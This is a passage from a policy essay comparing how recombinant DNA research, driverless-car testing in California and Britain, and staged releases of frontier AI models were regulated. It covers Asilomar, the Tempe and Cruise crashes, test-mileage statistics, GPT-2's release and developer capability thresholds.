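The first relaxation seems to have rested largely on expert judgement, since NIH did not publish a plan for a programme of risk experiments until 1979. But experience soon supported it. By 1983, according to Talbot, scientists had made millions of recombinant clones in thousands of laboratories, and nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard. Talbot was not a neutral judge, because he was deputy director of the institute that by then decided on revisions to the rules. The clean record could also mean that the containment had worked, but this is less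 likely because scientists later worked with much weaker precautions. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, conclude that the early fears about dangerous new microbes appear to have been "greatly overstated".

No injury from recombinant DNA research was demonstrated, so the question of who would pay for one was never seriously tested. The guidelines made each project's lead scientist responsible for following the rules and reporting accidents, which is different from being responsible for compensating a victim.

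The committee continued to work long after the original alarm. NIH amended the guidelines many times in the early 1990s and added containment rules for research on plants and animals (Federal Register, 1994). NIH's *Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee; Meeting* shows that the committee was still meeting in public in March 1997. By then much of its work concerned gene therapy. In 2019 NIH broadened the committee's role to advising on new biotechnologies in general. The guidelines still bind every institution that receives NIH money, and they now also cover synthetic DNA.

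### Public consent in Cambridge

The organisers of Asilomar had not consulted the people who lived near the laboratories. In February 1976 Harvard placed a classified ad in a Cambridge newspaper to announce a public meeting about a new laboratory. The ad did not mention recombinant DNA, and few people came. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how a newspaper story about "Biohazards at Harvard" then reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had a habit of picking fights with the university. He held hearings and asked why scientists wanted to do this work in one of the most densely populated cities in the country.

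The city council imposed a moratorium and appointed a board of residents to study the risk. Scheffler reports a three-month halt to all recombinant DNA work, while Talbot reports a six-month halt to P3 and P4 research only. The board included a nurse, an engineer, a social worker and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business. According to Talbot, none of the members knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. The board heard more than 75 hours of testimony, and in January 1977 it recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra restrictions. The council agreed, banned P4 work and set up a committee to oversee the universities' own committees.

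This delayed some research. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and one of Asilomar's organisers, complained that the city had forbidden experiments that NIH allowed. Harvard biologists had to borrow space in other laboratories until their own was ready. But residents with no training had examined the evidence and accepted most of what the experts proposed. This suggests that the public could have had a say earlier without stopping the research.

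When the biotechnology company Biogen wanted to open a laboratory in Cambridge in 1980, officials discovered that they had accidentally repealed the city's rules two years before. Biogen worked with the city to restore them. It accepted inspections and health monitoring, and its main objection was that the city might reconsider its permit every year. Another company, the Genetics Institute, first tried to open in neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules, but gave up after facing a hall of 200 sceptical residents and eventually settled in Cambridge. By 2024, ninety communities in the Boston area had passed their own regulations.

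Scheffler argues that companies and their lenders valued rules they could predict, even strict ones. Companies had other reasons to come to Cambridge, including the nearness of Harvard and MIT. The promise of jobs and tax revenue won over many critics, including Vellucci. The public's role also shrank. An industry group later promoted model regulations that left decisions to local health boards rather than public hearings.

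### What the critics say

In Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, Rice University historian Luis Campos describes three ways people remember Asilomar. Some see it as a model of scientists governing themselves, some as a needless disruption of research, and others as an elite shutting everyone else out.

The charge of needless disruption relies too much on hindsight. The scientists of 1975 did not have the evidence from Falmouth, and the harm from too little caution might have been impossible to undo. NIH also began correcting its excessive caution within two and a half years. This is close to what Collingridge recommended, which was to make decisions that can be reversed fairly easily.

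The complaint about self-policing is more serious, because the scientists who organised the meeting had an interest in the research going ahead. Alexander Capron, a lawyer who attended, recalls in WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* that most participants were excited about doing the work. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and control over research, but left him out. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that this kind of self-regulation protected scientists' autonomy for a while but produced distrust in the long run.

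Events in Cambridge partly support him, though residents also had older grievances against Harvard. In the scientists' defence, they made their commitments in front of journalists, and a government agency, NIH, then imposed stricter rules than they had asked for. But NIH also funded much of the research it regulated, a conflict of interest that an independent regulator would not have had.

Baltimore opened the conference by ruling out discussion of human genetic engineering and military uses of the technology. But many members of the public saw recombinant DNA as a step towards altering human beings, according to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the debates in Germany and the United States. The narrow agenda helped the participants reach agreement in less than four days. The anniversary summit in February 2025 had a much wider programme and more than 300 participants, including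 artists, students and regulators. It failed to produce a joint statement, according to the campaign group Inf'OGM.

It was reasonable to keep ethics and weapons out of a meeting about laboratory safety, as long as someone dealt with them elsewhere. Governments were already dealing with weapons through the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans their development and came into force a month after Asilomar, though it has no system of verification. Nothing comparable existed for the ethics of altering human beings.

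A third weakness was that the original guidelines bound only research that NIH supported (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Other federal agencies adopted them, but private companies remained free to ignore them. Members of Congress introduced sixteen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. NIH offered companies a voluntary scheme in 1980, and 51 companies had registered their safety committees by 1983. Some also asked for approval before growing altered bacteria in large volumes, for example to make insulin. However, Yi notes that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco broke the rules in the race to clone the insulin gene.

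The failure of the bills probably had one advantage, since NIH could revise its guidelines four times a year and Congress could hardly have revised a statute that often. It also left a gap in the law that towns had to fill one by one.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference* lists AI on the 2025 summit's programme alongside topics such as research on pathogens and biological weapons. Cobb's (2025) report from the event, *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, treats AI as something that could make biotechnology easier to misuse. Whether governments could regulate AI as NIH regulated recombinant DNA is a separate question, and the conditions of 1975 were unusually favourable to that kind of regulation.

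Imperiale said in a radio report carried by Michigan Public (2025) that few people could do biotechnology work at the time, but that the tools are now cheap and widespread. A pause among the few companies that train frontier AI models might still be feasible, but it would not cover everyone who uses or adapts a published model.

NIH also had leverage over the laboratories before any law existed, because it funded them with public money. Private investors fund most frontier AI, so a government that wants the same leverage needs legislation or a contract.

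Commercial pressure was weaker in 1975, though it had already begun. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, four months after Cohen and Boyer signed the letter calling for a pause. Berg knew about the application and worried that publicity would disrupt the discussion of safety, but most people at Asilomar did not know about it. In 1976, Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech. If the scientists had waited until then to propose a pause, they would have been asking companies to give up revenue, as anyone proposing a pause in AI must do now.

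Containment is harder to reproduce with AI. When a technician at Biogen poured five gallons of altered *E. coli* down a sink in 1982, the company could at least tell the city that the organism was not dangerous. Scientists could design a strain to die outside the laboratory, but a copied AI model works as well on a stranger's computer as on the developer's.

Relaxing the rules also depended on thousands of laboratories using the same strain of E. coli, K-12, for years, so that what one group learned about its safety helped all the others. AI developers replace their models too quickly for safety knowledge to build up in this way.

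## Driverless cars: permits by stage and who answers for a crash

Driverless cars eventually have to be tested in traffic, among people who never agreed to take part, whereas biologists could study altered bacteria in sealed labs. California manages the risk to the public by issuing permits in stages.

California's legislature passed the underlying law in 2012 and left the details to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The first rules took effect in September 2014 and allowed tests only with a driver behind the wheel. CalChamber Alert's *State OKs Driverless Testing, Public Use Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) describes a second set, in effect from April 2018, that let companies apply to test cars with nobody in the driver's seat and to offer them to the public. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*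 (2026) announces a much fuller version, adopted on 28 April 2026, that opened the scheme to heavy trucks for the first time.

### California's three permits

A company must start with a trained driver in the seat, go on to tests without one, and only then apply to run a commercial driverless service. The terms for both kinds of testing are in California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, and those for commercial service are in California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. For ordinary cars they come to this:

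| Stage | Gate | Main reports owed | Power to suspend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | Trials in controlled conditions that imitate the intended roads; a safety case; proof that the company can pay $5 million in damages | Every month: miles driven, system failures that made the driver take over, hard braking. Crashes on the federal timetable | 15 days' notice, or at once for an imminent hazard |
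| Testing without a driver | 50,000 miles with a safety driver; a safety case; remote staff who answer emergency calls within 30 seconds | Every month: miles driven, hard braking, cars stranded in a traffic lane. Crashes on the federal timetable | 15 days' notice, or at once for an imminent hazard |
| Commercial driverless service | 50,000 miles without a driver; a safety case; a DMV finding that the risk is not unreasonable; 30 days' public notice | Safety defects on the day the company tells the federal regulator; crashes and other operating data | 30 days' notice, or at once for an imminent hazard or for misrepresenting safety information |

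Trucks need 500,000 miles at each stage. The company may drive up to 400,000 of those in other states if it gives California the same reports on them.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the driving system does not pose an unreasonable risk. It must cover fourteen topics, including likely hazards, cyberattacks, misuse by passengers and what the car does after a crash. The DMV reviews the safety case and may bring in outside experts. This is a large change from federal practice. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has for nearly a decade only encouraged companies to publish safety assessments. It does not approve the assessments, and most companies have submitted general descriptions of their products.

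Nobody has defined "unreasonable risk", and this is the weak point. When NIH regulated recombinant DNA, it told biologists beforehand what evidence would let them move to a lower level of containment. California's companies know how many miles they need, but not how good the results have to be. The advantage of this vagueness is that officials can expect more of companies as the technology improves without rewriting the rules. But a company can't be sure of passing, and the public can't easily tell whether the DMV has been strict.

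The reporting duties are more exact. A hard-braking event, for example, occurs when a car slows by at least 3 metres per second while braking at more than 5 metres per second squared for half a second or longer, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles an hour or higher. A company must report every system failure that made a test driver take over, even if its own simulations suggest that no crash would have followed. It must also report any month in which nothing happened. The new monthly reports became due 120 days after the rules took effect.

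Covington lists what companies running commercial services must report, including collisions, mileage, stranded vehicles, system failures and traffic violations. The requirements depend on the permit and on whether the car needs a driver. Since July 2026, police officers who see a driverless car break a traffic law have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer, which must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours. Under the testing rules, the notice carries no fine and is meant to build a record that the DMV can use against the permit.

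Officials can also take smaller steps than suspension, such as cutting the number of cars, reducing the area or hours of operation, or requiring the company to put a person back in the vehicle. This makes the power easier to use, because a regulator that can only close a business down may hesitate until someone has been hurt. A company can demand a hearing, but doing so does not delay an immediate suspension of a commercial permit.

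Moving from one permit stage to the next takes a long time. According to Movemnt's *Autonomous vehicles logged 4 million test miles on California roads in 2024*, 31 companies held permits to test with a safety driver, six could test without one and three could operate commercially. To charge passengers, a company also needs permission from a second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission. CBT News reports that Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, drove more than 13 million test miles between 2014 and 2023 and obtained seven approvals before it could charge for driverless rides.

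Two gaps remain in the scheme. The first is that new driving software is not on the list of changes that require fresh approval. A company needs that approval, and usually another 25,000 miles of testing, to operate in a new area, on a new type of road, at different hours or at speeds more than 15 miles an hour above the approved maximum. The company must certify that it will update the software to improve safety, but it can replace much of what the DMV reviewed without driving the qualifying miles again. The omission is understandable, because requiring 25,000 miles for every update would delay urgent fixes. But it means the permit applies to a system that may differ a good deal from the one the company tested.

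The other gap is that the permits apply only to cars capable of driving without a person monitoring them. Tesla began offering what it called a robotaxi service in the San Francisco Bay Area, but with human drivers using its driver-assistance software, which state regulators do not regard as fully autonomous. A passenger may not notice much difference between this service and a test with a safety driver, but the test requires a permit and monthly reports.

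The rules may change. The California Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, vowed to challenge them in court, and some state and federal politicians promised to overturn them. Still, they let a public agency stop a company from moving to the next stage, whereas AI developers have mostly set their own conditions for each stage of a model's release.

### Why test miles cannot prove safety

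A 50,000-mile requirement is far too short to show how often a driverless car will kill someone. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse.

The calculation is short. Treat each mile as a separate trial with the same small probability of a death, p. If the fleet is exactly as dangerous as human drivers, p is 1.09 divided by 100 million, or 0.0000000109. The probability of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% standard of confidence requires enough miles that a fleet this dangerous would have no more than a 5% chance of getting through them without a death:

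(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million

*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* describes the same method, which is based on the binomial distribution. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover the distance. If one person died during the test, meeting the same standard would require about 435 million miles. Showing that the fleet was at least twice as safe as human drivers would take 550 million miles without a death.

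By the formula, a fleet a hundred times as deadly as human drivers would still have a 95% chance of completing California's required 50,000 miles without killing anyone, so the mileage alone reveals little about how deadly a fleet is. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) puts the total for all companies at just over 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. At that rate, the companies together would need about thirty years to drive the distance the formula requires.

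Injuries are much more common than deaths, so they provide evidence sooner. Human driving results in 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a fleet could meet the same standard after about 3.9 million miles without an injury. Hard braking and system failures are even more frequent, which is why the DMV collects data on them. But these data help only if they predict serious crashes, and researchers cannot check that until some have happened.

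The calculation holds only if the system and the way people use it stay the same from the first mile to the last, as Lorenzo Strigini, a researcher in software reliability, pointed out in an exchange quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. A company that updates its software every few weeks never completes 275 million miles with one version. It can argue that each update makes the car safer, which is often likely, but then it is relying on an engineering argument as well as on the mileage.

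Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not demonstrate that their cars were safe by test-driving alone before selling them. Simulations, closed tracks and safety cases can reduce the uncertainty, but some will remain when the public starts to use the cars, so somebody has to decide how much is acceptable.

### The cost of waiting

Kalra returned to that question with David Groves in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), also for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. They compared three policies, which would allow driverless cars onto the market once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. They used a computer model to estimate road deaths over several decades under each policy, varying how quickly people adopted the cars, how fast the cars improved and how safe they eventually became.

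In the short term, the early policy saved more lives than waiting under nearly all the conditions tested. In the long term, waiting led to a similar number of deaths at best, and to more than half a million additional deaths at worst.

Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and at the rate used above, about 33,000 people die on the roads annually. Replacing every car overnight with one 10% safer would save about 3,300 lives a year, or fewer than 100,000 over thirty years. Most of the half million lives saved must therefore come from better cars reaching more people sooner, because companies learn from experience on the road and buyers start switching earlier. Kalra and Groves found that waiting did about as well only if the cars improved quickly without wide use, which they considered implausible.

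That is a reasonable assumption, but much depends on it. A company can learn from a few thousand closely supervised cars, but it might not learn a hundred times as much from a hundred times as many. Gans's model also assumes that wider use brings faster discovery, though of harms rather than engineering improvements. The comparison also assumes that the public will tolerate early crashes. If those crashes turned people against the technology, the early policy could delay the better cars it was meant to speed up.

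The policy would also be hard to administer, because an agency told to admit any car 10% safer than a human driver would have to find out which cars those are. A fleet would need to drive more than 20 billion miles, during which about 200 people would die, to have even a 50% chance of confirming a 10% improvement in the death rate at the usual standard of confidence. The model applies to cars whose safety is already known, and no regulator has that knowledge at the start.

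The total number of lives saved also doesn't show whose lives they are. A pedestrian killed by a software fault might have been safe among human drivers. A minister might think that they may be right to accept that exchange for society as a whole and still owe something to the pedestrian's family.

### Waymo's record

Waymo's cars have now driven far enough for researchers to compare their crashes with those of human drivers. Kusano and colleagues (*Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025) examined 56.7 million miles driven without a person at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, up to January 2025. They used human drivers in the same cities as the benchmark and adjusted for Waymo's cars spending more time in some districts than in others.

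The cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or worse. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 92% less frequent, and injury crashes between vehicles at junctions were down 96%. The count included crashes that were another driver's fault. Chance is unlikely to explain differences this large, although the estimate for serious injuries has a wide margin of error because there were so few.

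Kusano and his co-authors worked for Waymo, though independent experts reviewed the paper for the journal and the company has published data that others can check. Human drivers fail to report many minor crashes, so the researchers had to estimate how many were missing. The comparison leaves out motorways. The human drivers include drunk drivers and people in old cars with few safety features, so the study does not show that Waymo would beat a sober driver in a new car by the same margin.

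It also cannot show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers, who at the national rate would cause only about 0.6 deaths over 56.7 million miles. Waymo's own tally had reached 127 million miles by September 2025, still less than half of the 275 million. The result also applies only to Waymo. Another company's cars may have different sensors, software and remote staff, so they would need their own record.

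An average can also hide a specific fault. Waymo's cars had low crash rates overall, but in December 2025 the company recalled its software after the cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses in Austin, which is illegal because children may be crossing. People noticed the fault because the buses carried cameras.

The technology is maturing, though, in the sense used earlier. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo covered 25.3 million miles and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than among human drivers. Insurers can begin to set prices with figures like these, which nobody could have produced without first letting the cars onto the road.

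### The death in Tempe

Elaine Herzberg was the first pedestrian known to have died after being hit by a self-driving test car. On the night of 18 March 2018, she was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when a Volvo fitted with Uber's driving system struck her at about 39 miles an hour. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was at the wheel.

Uber had already disputed California's permit requirement. In December 2016 it began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco without applying for a test permit, arguing that it did not need one because a person was always monitoring the car. The DMV cancelled the cars' registrations, and Uber sent them to Arizona, where the governor publicly welcomed them. Uber obtained a California permit a few months later but kept testing in Arizona under much looser supervision.

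The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not prosecute, reconstructed the crash. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded the record of her movement each time it changed the label, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from crossings.

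The system detected that a collision was coming 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action, to avoid violent braking at false alarms, and relied on the driver to step in. The company had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while its system was in control. Vasquez had been looking at her phone and looked up about a second before the crash.

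The board named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had assessed risks and supervised its drivers poorly, and had done too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The company had cut the crew of each car from two people to one the previous autumn. The board listed Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did among the contributing factors.

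The legal outcome was much narrower. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor said there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. In 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled privately with members of Herzberg's family within days of the death.

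The anthropologist Madeleine Elish had described this pattern before the crash, and explained it in full in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", the person nearest an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it. Elish's examples included the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both, public attention focused on the operators' mistakes, although the design of the controls had made it hard for them to understand what was happening.

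The idea fits Tempe only in part. Vasquez's job was to watch the road, and investigators found that she could probably have avoided the crash if she had done so. But people are bad at watching a machine that rarely needs their help, and Uber knew enough about this to put two people in each car at first. The company chose the delay, the staffing and the supervision. Vasquez deserved some of the blame, but prosecuting only her gave other companies little reason to choose differently.

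California's current rules require test drivers to have a clean record, including no drink-driving conviction in the past ten years, and to complete training suited to the maturity of the system. Companies must also explain how they limit fatigue among their remote drivers. The rules do not require a second person in a test car or a camera on the driver, either of which might have kept Vasquez watching the road.

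### How Cruise lost its permit

Five years later, a crash in San Francisco involved a car with no safety driver to blame. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street, throwing her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The human driver fled. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then stopped. It then misclassified the collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with severe injuries.

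The first impact might have been unavoidable, but the dragging was a fault in the car's design. Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, when they began to brief officials, but they played a video of the crash without mentioning it. The DMV said that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. Lawyers whom Cruise hired to investigate concluded that its staff had tried to play the full video, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing all of it. Even by that account, staff relied on officials to notice the most important fact, the dragging, for themselves. The lawyers blamed bad judgement and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and found no plan to deceive the DMV.

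The DMV obtained the complete footage more than a week after the crash. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service with immediate effect, because it considered the cars unsafe and because the company had misrepresented safety information. The other penalties followed over the next year:

| Authority | Penalty |
|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission, June 2024 | $112,500 for withholding information |
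| NHTSA, September 2024 | $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports, with extra reporting duties |
| US Department of Justice, November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine for a false report, under an agreement that deferred prosecution |

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) also stopped Cruise's passenger services, and its *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* shows the company's driverless permits as suspended. The fines total a little over $2.1 million, a trivial sum for a business on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. Losing the permits did far more damage. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed about a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the cost and growing competition.

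A staged permit system depends on honest information from the companies applying for permits. The DMV could act quickly because it could withdraw a permit without first proving a crime or waiting for a civil trial. But it had regulated the company for three weeks without knowing the truth, and during that time the company's cars might have done the same thing again. The DMV found out partly because other people had seen the video.

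The 2026 rules keep misrepresentation as a ground for immediate suspension. Companies must send the DMV the full text of their federal crash reports, and officials can demand further data and video. The storage requirement looks badly matched to the Cruise case, however, because it covers at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision, whereas the crucial evidence in San Francisco came from the seconds after it. Officials now have to request data from those later seconds separately, although the safety case must explain how the company will handle data after a crash.

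### Britain's answer

Parliament tried to settle responsibility in advance. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car may legally drive itself in Britain only if the government has authorised it, and every authorised car must have a named company, called an authorised self-driving entity, that answers for how it drives. Regulators can fine the company, order it to correct a fault or withdraw the authorisation. If the car has nobody on board who could take over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

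A person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge" while the car drives itself. Prosecutors cannot charge that person with an offence arising from how the car drove, such as speeding or dangerous driving. The user must still keep the car insured and roadworthy, and must take over if the system asks and allows enough time. After that, the user is responsible like any other driver.

This keeps ordinary owners out of the moral crumple zone. It would not have helped Vasquez, who was testing a car that no government had approved to drive itself. A British safety driver in the same position would still be legally responsible for the car, so people who supervise the least mature systems get the least protection.

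Under the Act, government inspectors will investigate incidents to find out what happened and reduce future risks, not to establish blame or liability. Air accident investigators have long worked this way, on the theory that people talk more freely when they are not giving evidence against themselves. The police and the regulator can still pursue their own cases. A company that gives false or misleading safety information commits a crime, and the senior managers involved may too. The penalties are heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. These offences are aimed at conduct like Cruise's in 2023.

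A separate, earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, governs compensation. The car's insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, so the victim does not have to prove that anyone could have foreseen the defect. In California, the victim still has to win a judgment, though the $5 million requirement ensures that a testing company has money to pay it.

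Parliament also set a higher standard than the one in RAND's early policy. The government's safety principles must be written with the aim of making driverless cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, a standard that leaves out the drunk and reckless drivers who pull down the average. Officials will find it as hard as their counterparts in California to prove that a new car meets it.

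The Act became law in May 2024, but its main parts depend on further regulations, and most of the scheme was not yet operating in June 2025, when the government last set out its timetable in detail. Ministers said then that they would bring forward a permit scheme for small commercial passenger services to spring 2026 and put the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, British drivers do not yet have the user's immunity, and anyone who takes their eyes off the road because the car seems to be driving itself safely is still legally responsible for what it does.

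## Frontier models released in stages, from GPT-2 to GPT-6 Astra

No regulator required the first well-known staged release of an AI model. In February 2019 OpenAI, the San Francisco company that later made ChatGPT, announced GPT-2, a program that could write a page of plausible English, but declined to publish the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) attributes the decision to concern that people might use the model to write fake news, impersonate others online or mass-produce abuse and spam. The company called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

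### Nine months with GPT-2

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI trained it on eight million web pages and built it in four sizes, measured by the number of parameters, which are the values that training adjusts. The larger versions generally wrote more coherently, so OpenAI released the smallest first and studied the risks between releases.

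| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Main evidence by then |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | OpenAI's own tests |
| May | 355 million | Online talk of misuse had declined, and others could already train a model this good |
| August | 774 million | Readers found much of GPT-2's writing credible, and more than five groups had reproduced the model |
| November | 1.5 billion | Readers found the largest version only slightly more credible than the one before, and OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse |

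OpenAI's first announcements put the three smaller versions at 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. Its later ones give the figures above.

Between stages of GPT-2's release, OpenAI worked with four research institutions and gave some of them access to versions it had not yet published. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that the company also monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation. Some people there discussed misusing the model, but they showed little technical understanding and built nothing that OpenAI could find. The company could not rule out misuse by governments or skilled criminals, who are much harder to observe.

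Cornell University researchers found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑2 6-month follow-up*. A person had selected the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. When the Cornell team later had people rate the text's credibility out of ten, the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. OpenAI's *GPT‑2 1.5B release* cites the small final increase as a reason to publish. But if a developer compares each model only with the previous release, every increase may look small while the total keeps growing.

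The other results were less reassuring. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies tested four ideologies and showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for their own cause. OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the largest GPT-2 model's output, but the company thought a detector would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time. If 100 posts out of 10,000 come from a machine, a detector that is right 95% of the time about both machine and human posts will catch 95 of the fakes but wrongly flag 495 posts by people, so about five out of six accusations will be false. At 99.9%, it will wrongly flag only about ten.

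OpenAI published the full model anyway. It had listed the factors it was weighing, such as ease of use and the likelihood that others would copy the model, but had not said what result would make it withhold the largest version. In August it said only that a partner's findings or real misuse could change its plans. The staged release was therefore a weak check, because OpenAI had set aside time to collect evidence without saying what the evidence had to show.

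The release also annoyed people who thought secrecy hindered research. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that it "sparked debate". Outsiders could not examine the largest model for bias, check OpenAI's claims about it or use it to build a detector unless the company chose them as partners. Those partnerships took long negotiations. The complaint is strongest for detection, because OpenAI found that detectors worked better when trained on the larger models' writing. OpenAI did publish hundreds of thousands of samples in May, which outside researchers could use.

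Partners may also hesitate to criticise a company that can cut off their access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, so that auditors don't have to stay on good terms with the developer.

GPT-2 did not stay secret for long. A student in Munich reproduced it and, after talking to other researchers, decided not to publish the result. A group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. By November other developers had released larger models, and OpenAI completed its staged release mainly to give the field a full example of the process. Machine-written propaganda had not become widespread by then. The delay may have helped prevent it, or the model may have written too poorly to be worth misusing.

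### Capability thresholds

With capability thresholds, a developer states in advance which abilities call for which precautions. The GPT-2 release had no such statement. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021, published an influential early version, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Its "AI Safety Levels" were loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, which are closely related to the P1 to P4 scale that NIH used for recombinant DNA.

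Under the policy, Anthropic's staff tested whether a model could significantly help someone with basic scientific training to make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, and whether it could do the work of a junior AI researcher. If a model reached a threshold, or if staff could not rule out that it had, the company had to protect the model's weights better against theft and make dangerous help harder to obtain. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided which level of safeguards a model needed. They applied the third level for the first time in May 2025, as a precaution, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.

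OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The April 2025 version covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up their own improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model and while it is developing a Critical one. A group of employees reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders then decide, and the board can overrule them.

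These documents are more precise than anything OpenAI wrote about GPT-2. They resemble NIH's system only to a limited extent, though, because NIH was separate from the laboratories, while Anthropic and OpenAI each choose the threshold, run the decisive tests and judge the results themselves.

A developer can also rewrite its policy. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its promise to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards were not ready for them. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that a pause by one developer could leave the public less safe if less careful ones carried on. It offered published safety plans and regular risk reports instead.

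The argument has some force, because a careful company that stops alone may lose both its customers and its influence over how others behave. But a company that will stop only when it is comfortably ahead has promised to stop only when it has little to lose, and every competitor can make the same excuse. OpenAI's framework has a similar exception, which allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly.

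### Mythos and the chosen defenders

Two months later, Anthropic would not sell Claude Mythos Preview to the public. Nolan (2026) reported on 7 April that the company feared the model would make large-scale cyberattacks more likely. It was unusually good at finding software flaws, including zero-day vulnerabilities, which the software's makers do not yet know about. Attackers could use this skill to break in, and defenders could use it to fix the flaws first.

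Anthropic therefore gave defenders early access. *Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports free software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The partners were to use the model for defensive work, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits for them. The list price was $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million tokens of output.

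By 2 June, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries would join, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and the company estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

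Anthropic decided who could use the model, and its case for widening access rested mostly on evidence that the model was useful. The ten thousand flaws show that defenders can do a lot with the model, but not how likely one of 200 organisations is to misuse it or let someone steal access. The number also overstates the immediate benefit, because people must check, report and repair each flaw, and Anthropic acknowledged that this work had become the bottleneck. Until a flaw is repaired, an attacker with a similar model can find it too.

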